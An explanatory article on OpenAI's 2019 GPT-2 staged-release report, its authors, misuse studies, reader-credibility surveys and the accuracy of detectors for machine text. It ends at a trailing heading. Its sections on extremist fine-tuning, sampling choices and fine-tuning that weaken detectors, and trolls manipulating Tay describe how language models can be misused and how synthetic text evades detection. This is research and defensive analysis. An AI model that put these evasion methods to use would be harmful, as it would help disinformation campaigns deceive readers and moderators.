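# OpenAI's 2019 report "Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models" and its authors

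## What was the report, and who wrote it?

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, is a report on how the research company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and what its staff and outside partners learned while doing so about misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. It held back the larger versions at first because its staff feared that people would use them to produce fake news, spam and online abuse. The report appeared with the third step in August 2019, and a longer version with more authors followed in November.

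AI researchers in 2019 routinely published their code and trained models with their papers so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI had broken with that custom, and many researchers objected. The report therefore combines evidence about GPT-2 with an argument for changing how the field publishes.

### What GPT-2 was

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to do this on 40 gigabytes of writing from about 8 million web pages. To keep out junk, it used only pages linked in posts on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI didn't train the model specifically for translation or question answering, but web text contains examples of both. OpenAI reported that the model had rudimentary skill at each in the blog post announcing it, *Better language models and their implications*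 (2019).

GPT-2 attracted attention for the quality of its prose. A user types an opening, and a program picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until there is a page or more. OpenAI's main example started from two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story in which a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz finds them. Toby Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, points out that the model could predict a plausible name for a scientist in the Andes. In the same story, the unicorns have four horns. OpenAI listed other failures, such as fires that burn under water, and estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on well-covered subjects like Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects.

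GPT-2 improved on previous test records by uneven amounts. One common measure, perplexity, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 18 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 18 equally likely words, so lower is better. GPT-2 cut the record from 39.14 to 18.34 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, but only from 18.3 to 17.48 on the larger WikiText-103. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 63.24%, compared with a previous best of 59.23% and human scores above 95%. Researchers disagreed about whether these gains were a leap, and one whom Shevlane quotes mocked the idea that an improvement of 0.8 in perplexity had made a model dangerous.

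A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's first posts gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117M, 345M and 762M. The larger versions produced coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could treat size as a rough scale of risk. All four are small by present standards. In *Import AI 480*, a November 2026 issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark described how a startup trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest GPT-2.

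Releasing a model's weights means putting the file of numbers on the internet. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking, share it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts they choose. The developer cannot take the file back. OpenAI had shown what fine-tuning could do by training GPT-2 on Amazon reviews until it could generate new reviews for a given star rating and product category.

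A licence offers little protection once a model's weights are public. GPT-2's licence asked people to use the model responsibly and to label its output, but Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce it. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that nobody could practically enforce such terms around the world, for example against authoritarian governments. OpenAI therefore had to exercise control before release. In February 2019 it withheld the weights of the three larger models, along with the training data and the training code.

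### Four releases in nine months

Solaiman and colleagues give the sequence by month in an appendix, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November.

| 2019 | Model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | Blog post, technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
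| August | 774M | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | Revised report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI first called this a staged release in May, in an update to its February post. The original post had called it "an experiment in responsible disclosure", gave no schedule for the larger models, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. The update defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models over time, which gives people a chance to study each model and its effects before the next one comes out. In August, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had chosen "a staged release process" and had released the smallest model in February as part of it. This simplifies the history a little, since the public record for February shows a decision to withhold, and the plan for releasing the rest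 seems to have taken shape over the following three months.

OpenAI's reasons for going ahead also changed at each stage. In May it judged that many groups could already build something like the 355M model, which weakened the case for withholding it. It also began sharing the two largest models privately with outside researchers. In August OpenAI reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and planned to release the 1.5B model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model gave it reason to stop. By November other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI continued with its plan, partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

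### Why OpenAI held the larger models back

In February 2018, before GPT-2, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) raised the problem of openness in AI research. Its 26 authors included Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, and Jack Clark of OpenAI, who became the second and third authors on the GPT-2 report. Another was Dario Amodei, who later signed the February 2019 post about GPT-2.

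They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. In Shevlane's account, they argued that AI is a dual-use technology. A system that examines software for vulnerabilities, for example, is useful to both attackers and defenders. Attackers may struggle to get expensive hardware, but software and scientific findings spread easily, and other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. The 2018 authors asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result, or withhold it, for security reasons. They left the question open and called for debate.

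Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a charter, a short statement of its principles. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI lab was making that argument in public at the time. OpenAI quoted the line in its February post on GPT-2 and presented the decision to withhold as possibly the first application of that principle.

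The best source on what happened inside the company is Shevlane's thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that staff had played with GPT-2 throughout its development in 2018 and wondered aloud whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some colleagues urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport using GPT-2 to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting which ones it had produced on the first attempt, and they grew more alarmed.

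OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly out of fear of misuse, but Cameron and a second member of the policy team also described the decision as symbolic. Cameron reasoned that progress was fast, and that if the field waited until models were plainly dangerous before changing its publishing habits, it would have had no practice. It was better, in Cameron's view, to begin while the exercise still looked like "a big joke". On this reasoning, OpenAI had grounds to withhold GPT-2 even if the model turned out to be harmless. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the nervousness about GPT-2's weights misplaced. He was conceding a point about the fear of misuse, which doesn't undermine the argument for practice.

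In January 2019 a Google team published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others took this as a sign that Google would soon publish similar work without special care. OpenAI wanted to be first, and Shevlane gives two reasons why the order mattered. Withholding a model delays nothing if an equivalent is already public, and the first lab to speak could set the terms of the discussion about machine-generated text.

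These are recollections by people who had a controversial decision to explain, and Cameron's date from around 2020. Most of what they told Shevlane fits documents from the time. In the February post, OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right and argued that the field would eventually have to face the question. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement they did not know whether, or how quickly, other labs would develop and publish similar systems. OpenAI did not mention the wish to get ahead of Google in the February post.

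### The August and November versions

The August version has eight authors, listed in descending order of contribution. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell come first, followed by Ariel Herbert-Voss, Jeff Wu, Alec Radford and Jasmine Wang. Herbert-Voss listed his affiliation as Harvard University, and the other seven listed OpenAI. They described the releases so far, surveyed how people were using GPT-2, assessed who might misuse it, tested ways of detecting its output, examined the model for bias, and ended with recommendations on publishing. They also asked for feedback to inform OpenAI's pending decision on the 1.5B model.

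In November the author list grew to fifteen. Gretchen Krueger and Jong Wook Kim joined from OpenAI, along with five outside researchers. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had surveyed readers on whether they found GPT-2's news stories credible, and Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie had tested whether extremists could use the model for propaganda. Their studies form two long appendices. The August version had already summarised early findings from both groups, and its acknowledgements list four of the five for their comments. The November acknowledgements add Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and Connor Leahy, who had all worked on replicating GPT-2 outside OpenAI.

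In the August conclusion, the authors wrote that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse". In November they changed this to "minimal evidence of planned misuse". The second claim is much weaker, because it concerns what OpenAI's monitoring had found and leaves open how people could misuse the model. It was also easier to defend, since the report now included the propaganda study.

Kreps, McCain and the propaganda researchers came into the project through what OpenAI called partnerships. OpenAI gave outside groups access to unreleased models, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text, or both. It announced four partners, each with its own subject:

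- Cornell University: how susceptible people are to disinformation that language models generate.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism: how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon: a series of "bias probes", prompts that bring out the associations in a model's answers.
- The University of Texas at Austin: whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning on specialised texts, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

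Only the Cornell and Middlebury work became appendices to the November version. The partners brought expertise that OpenAI lacked, but OpenAI had picked them and supplied the models, so their studies fall somewhere between in-house research and an outside check. OpenAI staff also talked to companies that disinformation campaigns might target and to activists who worked on online abuse, and discussed GPT-2 in Congress. Clark gave a talk at the Global Engagement Center, a US government body concerned with foreign disinformation.

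### The authors, then and now

Solaiman, the lead author, started and led OpenAI's research on bias and social impact and led its public policy work, according to Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*. A TechCrunch interview, reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Women In AI*, credits her with leading the new approach to GPT-2's release. She then spent nearly a year as an AI policy manager at the property company Zillow before joining Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face had withheld some of its own language models in 2019, and the GPT-2 report cites this as an example of caution. Solaiman became the company's head of global policy and has been its Chief Policy Officer since 2025, according to the *Irene Solaiman* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Her best-known later paper, on the "gradient" of generative AI release, builds on the GPT-2 work by laying out a range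 of options from a fully closed model to a fully open one, with staged release in between.

Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI by the time of GPT-2 and worked on policy research there until October 2024. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. To establish whether GPT-2 was safe to release, the 2019 report relied, by contrast, on OpenAI's own monitoring, supported by partners the company had chosen.

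Clark ran OpenAI's policy work in 2019. He left to help found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, with a group that included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had also signed the February post on GPT-2. He still writes his newsletter. In the same November 2026 issue, he covered the proof of a conjecture in quantum computing, found by a startup's system that ran on a non-public Anthropic model. He did not comment on the model being non-public, though a lab's decision to withhold a model had made headlines in 2019.

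Askell, who trained as a philosopher, did policy research at OpenAI and then also went to Anthropic, where she works on the character and values of its Claude models. Herbert-Voss went from Harvard to security research at OpenAI and later co-founded RunSybil, a company that uses AI to find security weaknesses in software. Kreps, a political scientist, has stayed at Cornell, where she directs the Tech Policy Institute and studies how new technologies affect politics and war.

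Five of the remaining authors worked at OpenAI: Radford, Wu, Wang, Krueger and Kim. Radford and Wu are listed first and second on the technical paper that introduced GPT-2. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie belonged to the Middlebury center, and McCain co-wrote the survey of readers with Kreps.

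## Could GPT-2 be misused, and did readers believe its text?

Between GPT-2's first and last releases, OpenAI's staff looked for signs that anyone was trying to misuse it. Their partners at Middlebury and Cornell tested whether the model could write propaganda and whether readers would believe its news stories.

### Who might misuse it, and what OpenAI saw

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier is people with little of either, who may act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier is people who can program and would build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier is advanced persistent threats, the security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

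Unskilled people can still do damage, as trolls did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Tay replied to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote, so trolls fed it offensive phrases until it posted offensive tweets, and Microsoft removed it. GPT-2 didn't learn from its users, which made that kind of attack unlikely, but trolls could still give it malicious prompts. In the middle tier, programmers had already built bots that let people use GPT-2 on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Solaiman and colleagues saw a high potential for harm because many malicious groups organise on those sites, but they thought a finished malicious application was still some way off.

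OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February. The discussion had declined by the May release. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and staff found no clear cases of them sharing malicious code and only a few explicit public plans. Before the November release, staff reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), but no sign that anyone had written code for it.

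This evidence is stronger for some tiers than for others. OpenAI treated public discussion as an early sign of private development, which makes sense for amateurs who coordinate on open forums, but a state agency or an organised criminal group has no reason to post its plans there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the top tier was the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2, that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting it, and that several governments had already experimented with language models. They therefore concluded only that threats from the lower tiers were less immediate than they had thought. In its November post, OpenAI described the result more broadly as "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it added that it couldn't be aware of all threats.

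The timing weakens the evidence further. Until May, only the 124M model was public, so the decline in interest that spring concerned the least capable version. The 774M model had been out for less than three months when OpenAI released the largest one. Solaiman and colleagues also didn't name the forums or count the posts, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

They made a forecast that later events can test. It was still hard to get GPT-2 to produce convincing template messages consistently without a person checking them, and they reasoned that this gave someone an incentive to build a public service for generating text at scale. They thought such a service would be a substantial threat because it would let unskilled people do what only programmers could do before. They compared it to an app for making deepfakes and to LOIC, a simple program for knocking websites offline. They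 couldn't predict when it would appear.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, at Middlebury, studied how extremists could use GPT-2 to introduce new recruits to an ideology and to signal to existing members by inserting extreme passages into ordinary conversations. Extremists who flood the comments under a popular video may not care much what the comments say, as long as they roughly answer the original post and take the right ideological line. A model could therefore be useful to them well before it could write a reliable news story.

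The three researchers gathered manifestos, speeches and political writings from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and generated about 50 passages from each copy, always starting from the same neutral phrase.

They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they used two indirect measures. The first was a keyword count that picks out words common in one set of texts and rare in the others. The top words from the fine-tuned models matched their ideologies, while those from the ordinary GPT-2 covered many subjects. The second was topic clustering, in which software groups passages by shared vocabulary. One clustering method separated the passages clearly by ideology. With another, three of the four ideologies stood out, but right-wing extremism did not.

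These results are good evidence that GPT-2 quickly picks up an ideology's vocabulary. They are weaker evidence that it can write effective propaganda, since a model trained on Lenin will tend to use Lenin's words whether or not its argument is coherent. In one passage, the white-supremacist model produced several lines that seemed to argue against white supremacy. The researchers traced this to a manifesto that presents opposing arguments in order to rebut them.

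In the body of the report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the Middlebury group had "confirmed" that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. The group's appendix shows only that fine-tuned text got past an automatic detector more often. It includes a plan to survey extremism experts and ordinary people, but no test on readers.

Cost mattered as much as quality, since anyone with the weights could repeat the exercise. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) recalled in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that the training had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, which they had chosen to match what a group without a state sponsor could afford.

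### The Cornell surveys

Kreps and McCain asked whether ordinary readers would find GPT-2's news stories credible. They ran several rounds with different methods, so a percentage from one round can't be compared with a score from another.

For the first round, they imagined a campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a story and GPT-2 fills in the rest. They took the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had the 355M model continue it 20 times, and kept the three most convincing versions. Each of 500 respondents read the real opening, followed by either one of these three continuations or the rest of the real article. According to *Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of Kreps and McCain's *Foreign Affairs* article, 83% of those who read the real story found it credible, compared with 72% for the most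 credible GPT-2 story and 58% for the least. About a quarter of those who read the real story would have shared it on social media, and the rate for the least credible GPT-2 story was statistically indistinguishable from that.

In its August post, OpenAI quoted the 72% and the 83% and noted that a human had selected the samples. It left out the 58%, so GPT-2's text looked closer in credibility to the *Times* than it was across the three stories. OpenAI wrote that findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

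The stories shown to readwere selected, but fairly loosely. Kreps, McCain and Brundage later published the surveys as a journal article, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In its methods appendix, they explained that they had looked for stories without grammatical errors, factual errors or sudden changes of subject. One output had drifted from Kim Jong Un to a recipe for Easter cake. Yet two of the three 355M stories printed in the article's appendix contain factual errors. One calls the congressman Ted Lieu the chairman of a committee that doesn't exist, and another says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. More than half the readers of each story found it credible.

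Kreps and McCain then tested the two larger models, again with hand-picked stories. Because credibility had been so high in the first round, they made the task harder by sometimes giving the model only one real sentence to start from. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues put credibility at about 66% for the 355M model overall (its best story scored 72%) and about 75% for both the 774M and 1.5B models, which was statistically similar to the real articles. One 774M story scored higher than the real article.

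Hand-picked stories show what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. Someone sending mass spam wouldn't read every message, so in October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran a round without an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three models, all starting from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program removed stray lines such as advertisements and newsletter sign-ups. About 200 people per model then each read a different story.

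Each reader rated the story from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings, for a total between 3 and 12, and rescaled it to a "credibility index" from 1 to 10, which amounts to subtracting two. A reader who gave the second-best answer to all three questions, such as "somewhat believable", would score the story 7.

The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. The average reader of the largest model's unedited stories therefore came very close to "somewhat" on all three questions. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. More readers found the 1.5B model's stories fully convincing, with 19 of 200 giving perfect ratings, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

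Readers often noticed mistakes and excused them. Accuracy ratings varied more between the models than believability or clarity ratings did, but believability mattered more to whether people found a story credible. Many who noticed errors or missing sources still judged a story by whether its events sounded plausible. One respondent wrote that a story "fits with how N. Korea behave". Many said they couldn't follow a logical thread, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the story had no human author.

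All of these figures come from tests of a single news article about a distant event, whose details few readers could check from memory. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were more female, more Democratic and better educated than Americans overall. Kreps and McCain thought the extra education might make them more alert to errors, in which case the public would be easier to fool. A larger problem is that nobody in the automated round read a human-written story for comparison, so a score of 6.91 could be close to what ordinary journalism would get or well below it.

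OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the 1.5B model. It was right to compare the model with the already public 774M version, because the decision depended on what the new release would add. But an average over unedited stories provides little evidence about a campaign that picks its best material, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the 1.5B model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs. The survey also did not test fine-tuned models, which the Middlebury group had examined for misuse.

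### Credible text and changed minds

Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran a further experiment to test whether stories about immigration changed readers' opinions, since a reader can believe a story without changing their mind. They took stories about migrants from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. Participants read an original story, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content.

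People found the original story from their own political side the most credible, even though the stories carried no outlet's name. Warnings lowered credibility in some cases. For example, they made Democrats more doubtful of the Huffington Post version, but not of the Fox News version, because Democrats already thought so little of it. None of the stories changed attitudes to immigration. In their summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they studied.

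That finding made GPT-2 look less dangerous, and an OpenAI employee co-wrote the paper that reported it. The paper disclosed that Kreps paid for the research from her own funds and that OpenAI provided early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. The experiment also measured only how brief exposure affected views that many Americans already held firmly. The three authors suggested that others try material tailored to particular groups.

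In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain questioned whether changed minds were the right thing to measure. They argued that the Russian organisation behind much of the disinformation in the 2016 American election had tried to deepen existing views. A propagandist might also publish so much noise that people stop paying attention to the news. A survey of people's views on a policy before and after they read one article would show neither effect. Their argument is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

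### Extremist text after GPT-2

Within a year, OpenAI built the public service that Solaiman and colleagues had foreseen. In 2020 it offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which lets outside programs send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI kept the weights and could monitor users or cut them off, which it couldn't do with GPT-2.

McGuffie and Newhouse repeated their extremism research on GPT-3, with access from OpenAI, and found that it eliminated most of the work GPT-2 had required. With GPT-2, they had needed a large collection of texts and hours of training for each ideology. A model trained on white-supremacist manifestos couldn't easily switch to Islamist material, and everything it wrote kept the tone of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt. It could imitate forum discussions with several speakers, and it produced extremist text in Russian from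 English instructions. To avoid exaggerating GPT-3's abilities, they printed only results from their first or second attempt at each prompt.

They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more worried about copies of the technology that had none. As in 2019, they judged how well the text matched real extremist writing and didn't measure whether it recruited anyone. *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later concluded that the cost of making extremist content was "about to plummet".

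By then, researchers were also looking more closely at the top tier. Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) quoted a report's judgment that foreign governments, especially China and Russia, were well able to use a system like GPT-3, and that training and running one would be harder for them but almost certainly possible.

### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

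Since early 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on accounts it has banned. These reports are better evidence of misuse than forum monitoring because the company can see what people ask its models to do, but they cover only misuse that OpenAI detected on its own services.

OpenAI has since documented the kinds of spam and influence campaigns that Solaiman and colleagues worried about. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who responded and sent them to Telegram, where human operators worked alongside automated replies. The scammers' messages suggested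 they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify those figures.

In 2019 OpenAI had found no one writing code to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They also used it to polish internal work reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the same month, describes two groups of accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned.

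The warning about states has held up best. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. According to OpenAI, the wider effort appeared to involve thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI saw the status reports only because the user pasted them into ChatGPT, and monitoring public forums would probably not have found them.

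Influence operations still need people, however, even with automation. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, Kreps and McCain warned that foreign governments might soon influence readers quickly and cheaply with "no St. Petersburg troll farm needed". But the Chinese operation appeared to employ at least hundreds of staff. A Russian group called Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, and accounts apparently based in different parts of the world then posted them.

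Fluent text has not guaranteed an audience either. Some AI-generated posts in OpenAI's February 2026 cases got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting account more likely explained the difference. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed research institute with ChatGPT posts that typically drew few views. Their Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators mostly copied real scholarship to make the institute's website look respectable. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

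## How well could its text be detected, and what biases did tests show?

Software recognised GPT-2's text much better than people did. In the Cornell survey of unedited stories, no reader suggested that a story was not written by a human, while OpenAI's best detector labelled about 95% of texts correctly. It did so under favourable conditions, and even 95% accuracy was too low to rely on a detector alone. OpenAI's tests for bias were much smaller, and its staff called them preliminary.

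### Sampling methods and kinds of detector

A sampling method is the rule for picking each next word from GPT-2's probabilities. OpenAI tested its detectors on text from three methods:

- Plain sampling (also called temperature 1) follows the model's probabilities exactly, so a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance turns up about once in a thousand times.
- Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely words. OpenAI set k to 40.
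- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, considers the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. The group shrinks when the model is confident and grows when it isn't.

Plain sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely word, which can derail a passage. Top-k and nucleus sampling prevent this by excluding unlikely words, but they leave a statistical trace because people do use such words. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. If nucleus sampling keeps only the words that make up the top 96% of probability, every word the machine writes comes from that group. If the model predicted human writing perfectly, each word a person wrote would have a 96% chance of falling in the group, so a 100-word human passage would have about a 1.7% chance (0.96 to the power of 100) of staying entirely within it.

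Solaiman and colleagues grouped detectors into three kinds. A simple classifier learns from scratch to separate human from synthetic text, for example by counting words. A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model, without further training, to calculate how probable the text is under that model. A fine-tuned detector is a language model trained further on labelled examples of human and synthetic text.

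### What OpenAI's detectors achieved

OpenAI published a simple classifier in May 2019. It counts single words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and calculates the probability that a text is synthetic. Half of the test texts were human-written pages from the collection used to train GPT-2, so guessing would score 50%. Clark, Radford and Wu listed the results in notes published with the code:

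| Model | Plain sampling | Top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

The classifier's accuracy fell 14 points from the smallest model to the largest with plain sampling, but only four points with top-k sampling. Clark and colleagues found that top-k text used too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, a difference that word counts can detect.

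OpenAI's zero-shot detector used GPT-2 to calculate the total probability of a text, then applied a cutoff. Solaiman and colleagues report that the 1.5B model detected top-k text with 83% to 85% accuracy, though the earlier notes give 81.8%. Either way, it was less accurate than a detector that counted words. GPT-2 assigned lower probability to plainly sampled text than to human writing, but higher probability to top-k text, so anyone using a single cutoff has to know in advance which sampling method to look for.

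For the November release, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect GPT-2's text. RoBERTa is a language model that learns by filling in missing words from the context on both sides, and it isn't designed to write text. The detector reached about 95% accuracy on text from the 1.5B model.

Solaiman and colleagues then tested the detector on text unlike its training examples. They trained a version on each combination of the four model sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each version on all twelve combinations. A detector trained on top-k text from the 1.5B model scored 99% on more top-k text from that model, 73% on nucleus text and 50%, no better than chance, on plainly sampled text. It had probably learned to treat a lack of rare words as a sign of machine-written text, so it classified plainly sampled text as human.

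A detector trained on nucleus text did much better, scoring between 94% and 96% on all three kinds of text from the 1.5B model. One likely reason is that OpenAI varied the nucleus cutoff between 80% and 100%, and a cutoff of 100% is the same as plain sampling, so the training examples covered a wide range. OpenAI trained the detector it released to the public on a mixture of plainly sampled and nucleus text, according to the instructions for its *GPT-2 Output Detector*.

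The size of the model that wrote the training examples also affected detection. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text from the 124M model scored 99% on that model's text but 79% on the 1.5B model's. One trained on the 1.5B model's text scored 96% or 97% across all four sizes. Defenders who can study only a small public model are therefore at a disadvantage against someone with a larger private one.

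Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. The transfer tests used passages of roughly 350 words. In a separate test, accuracy passed about 90% only when passages reached around 70 words, which is longer than most social media comments. Training on passages of random length improved detection of short ones.

### Which model detects best?

Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had instead concluded that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself. They built GROVER, a model with the same design as GPT-2 but trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles, which could write an article to match a given headline, date and publication. They reported that GROVER detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives.

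Their explanation follows from how nucleus sampling works, which is by excluding words to which the generator assigns low probability. A detector can detect that these words are missing only if it can estimate those probabilities, and a copy of the generator does this best.

Some of GROVER's advantage came from size, since the version that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters and the rival detectors were much smaller. Among detectors of around 350 million parameters, GROVER scored 80% on articles generated by the largest version of GROVER, GPT-2 scored 70% and BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, scored 68%. GPT-2 is also a generator, but it did barely better than BERT. This suggests that GROVER benefited more from being trained on the same news articles as the generator than from being a generator itself.

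Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa was consistently better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of the same size. They suggested that a model that reads in both directions is better at detection, even if it is less useful for writing. The GPT-2 detector shared the generator's training material but was still less accurate, so shared training material doesn't fully explain how well a detector performs. Zellers and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, but the two groups tested different detectors on different kinds of text, and RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT, so their results don't settle which approach is better in general. The disagreement mattered for policy because Zellers and colleagues used their result to argue for releasing large generators. OpenAI replied that release also enables misuse and that defences can fail.

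### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags as synthetic. Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic, and a detector labels 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the synthetic texts, but also 5% of the 9,900 human texts, which is 495 false alarms. Only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

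If the detector were 99.9% accurate, it would catch nearly all of the synthetic texts with about 10 false alarms, and about 91% of its flags would be right. At 99.99% accuracy, about 99% of its flags would be right. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that a detector in actual use would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%. OpenAI's tests used equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, which made false alarms look much less serious than they would be on a website where most writers are human.

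Someone trying to avoid detection could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned the 1.5B model on Amazon reviews and used top-k sampling, the simple classifier's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of the drop to the reviews being shorter than web pages. The zero-shot detector's accuracy fell less, to 76%.

The Middlebury researchers ran text from their extremist models through the public GROVER detector, which missed most of it but almost never misclassified human writing. They argued that even if the detector flagged only one or two percent of the texts from an account or network, experts would have grounds to suspect a language model.

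That argument depends on a very low rate of false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, a person who writes every post by hand will see about 1% of them flagged. The Middlebury group's sample was too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Their proposal could work for a network with thousands of posts, but only after a much larger test on human extremist writing.

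### Helping readers, and looking beyond the text

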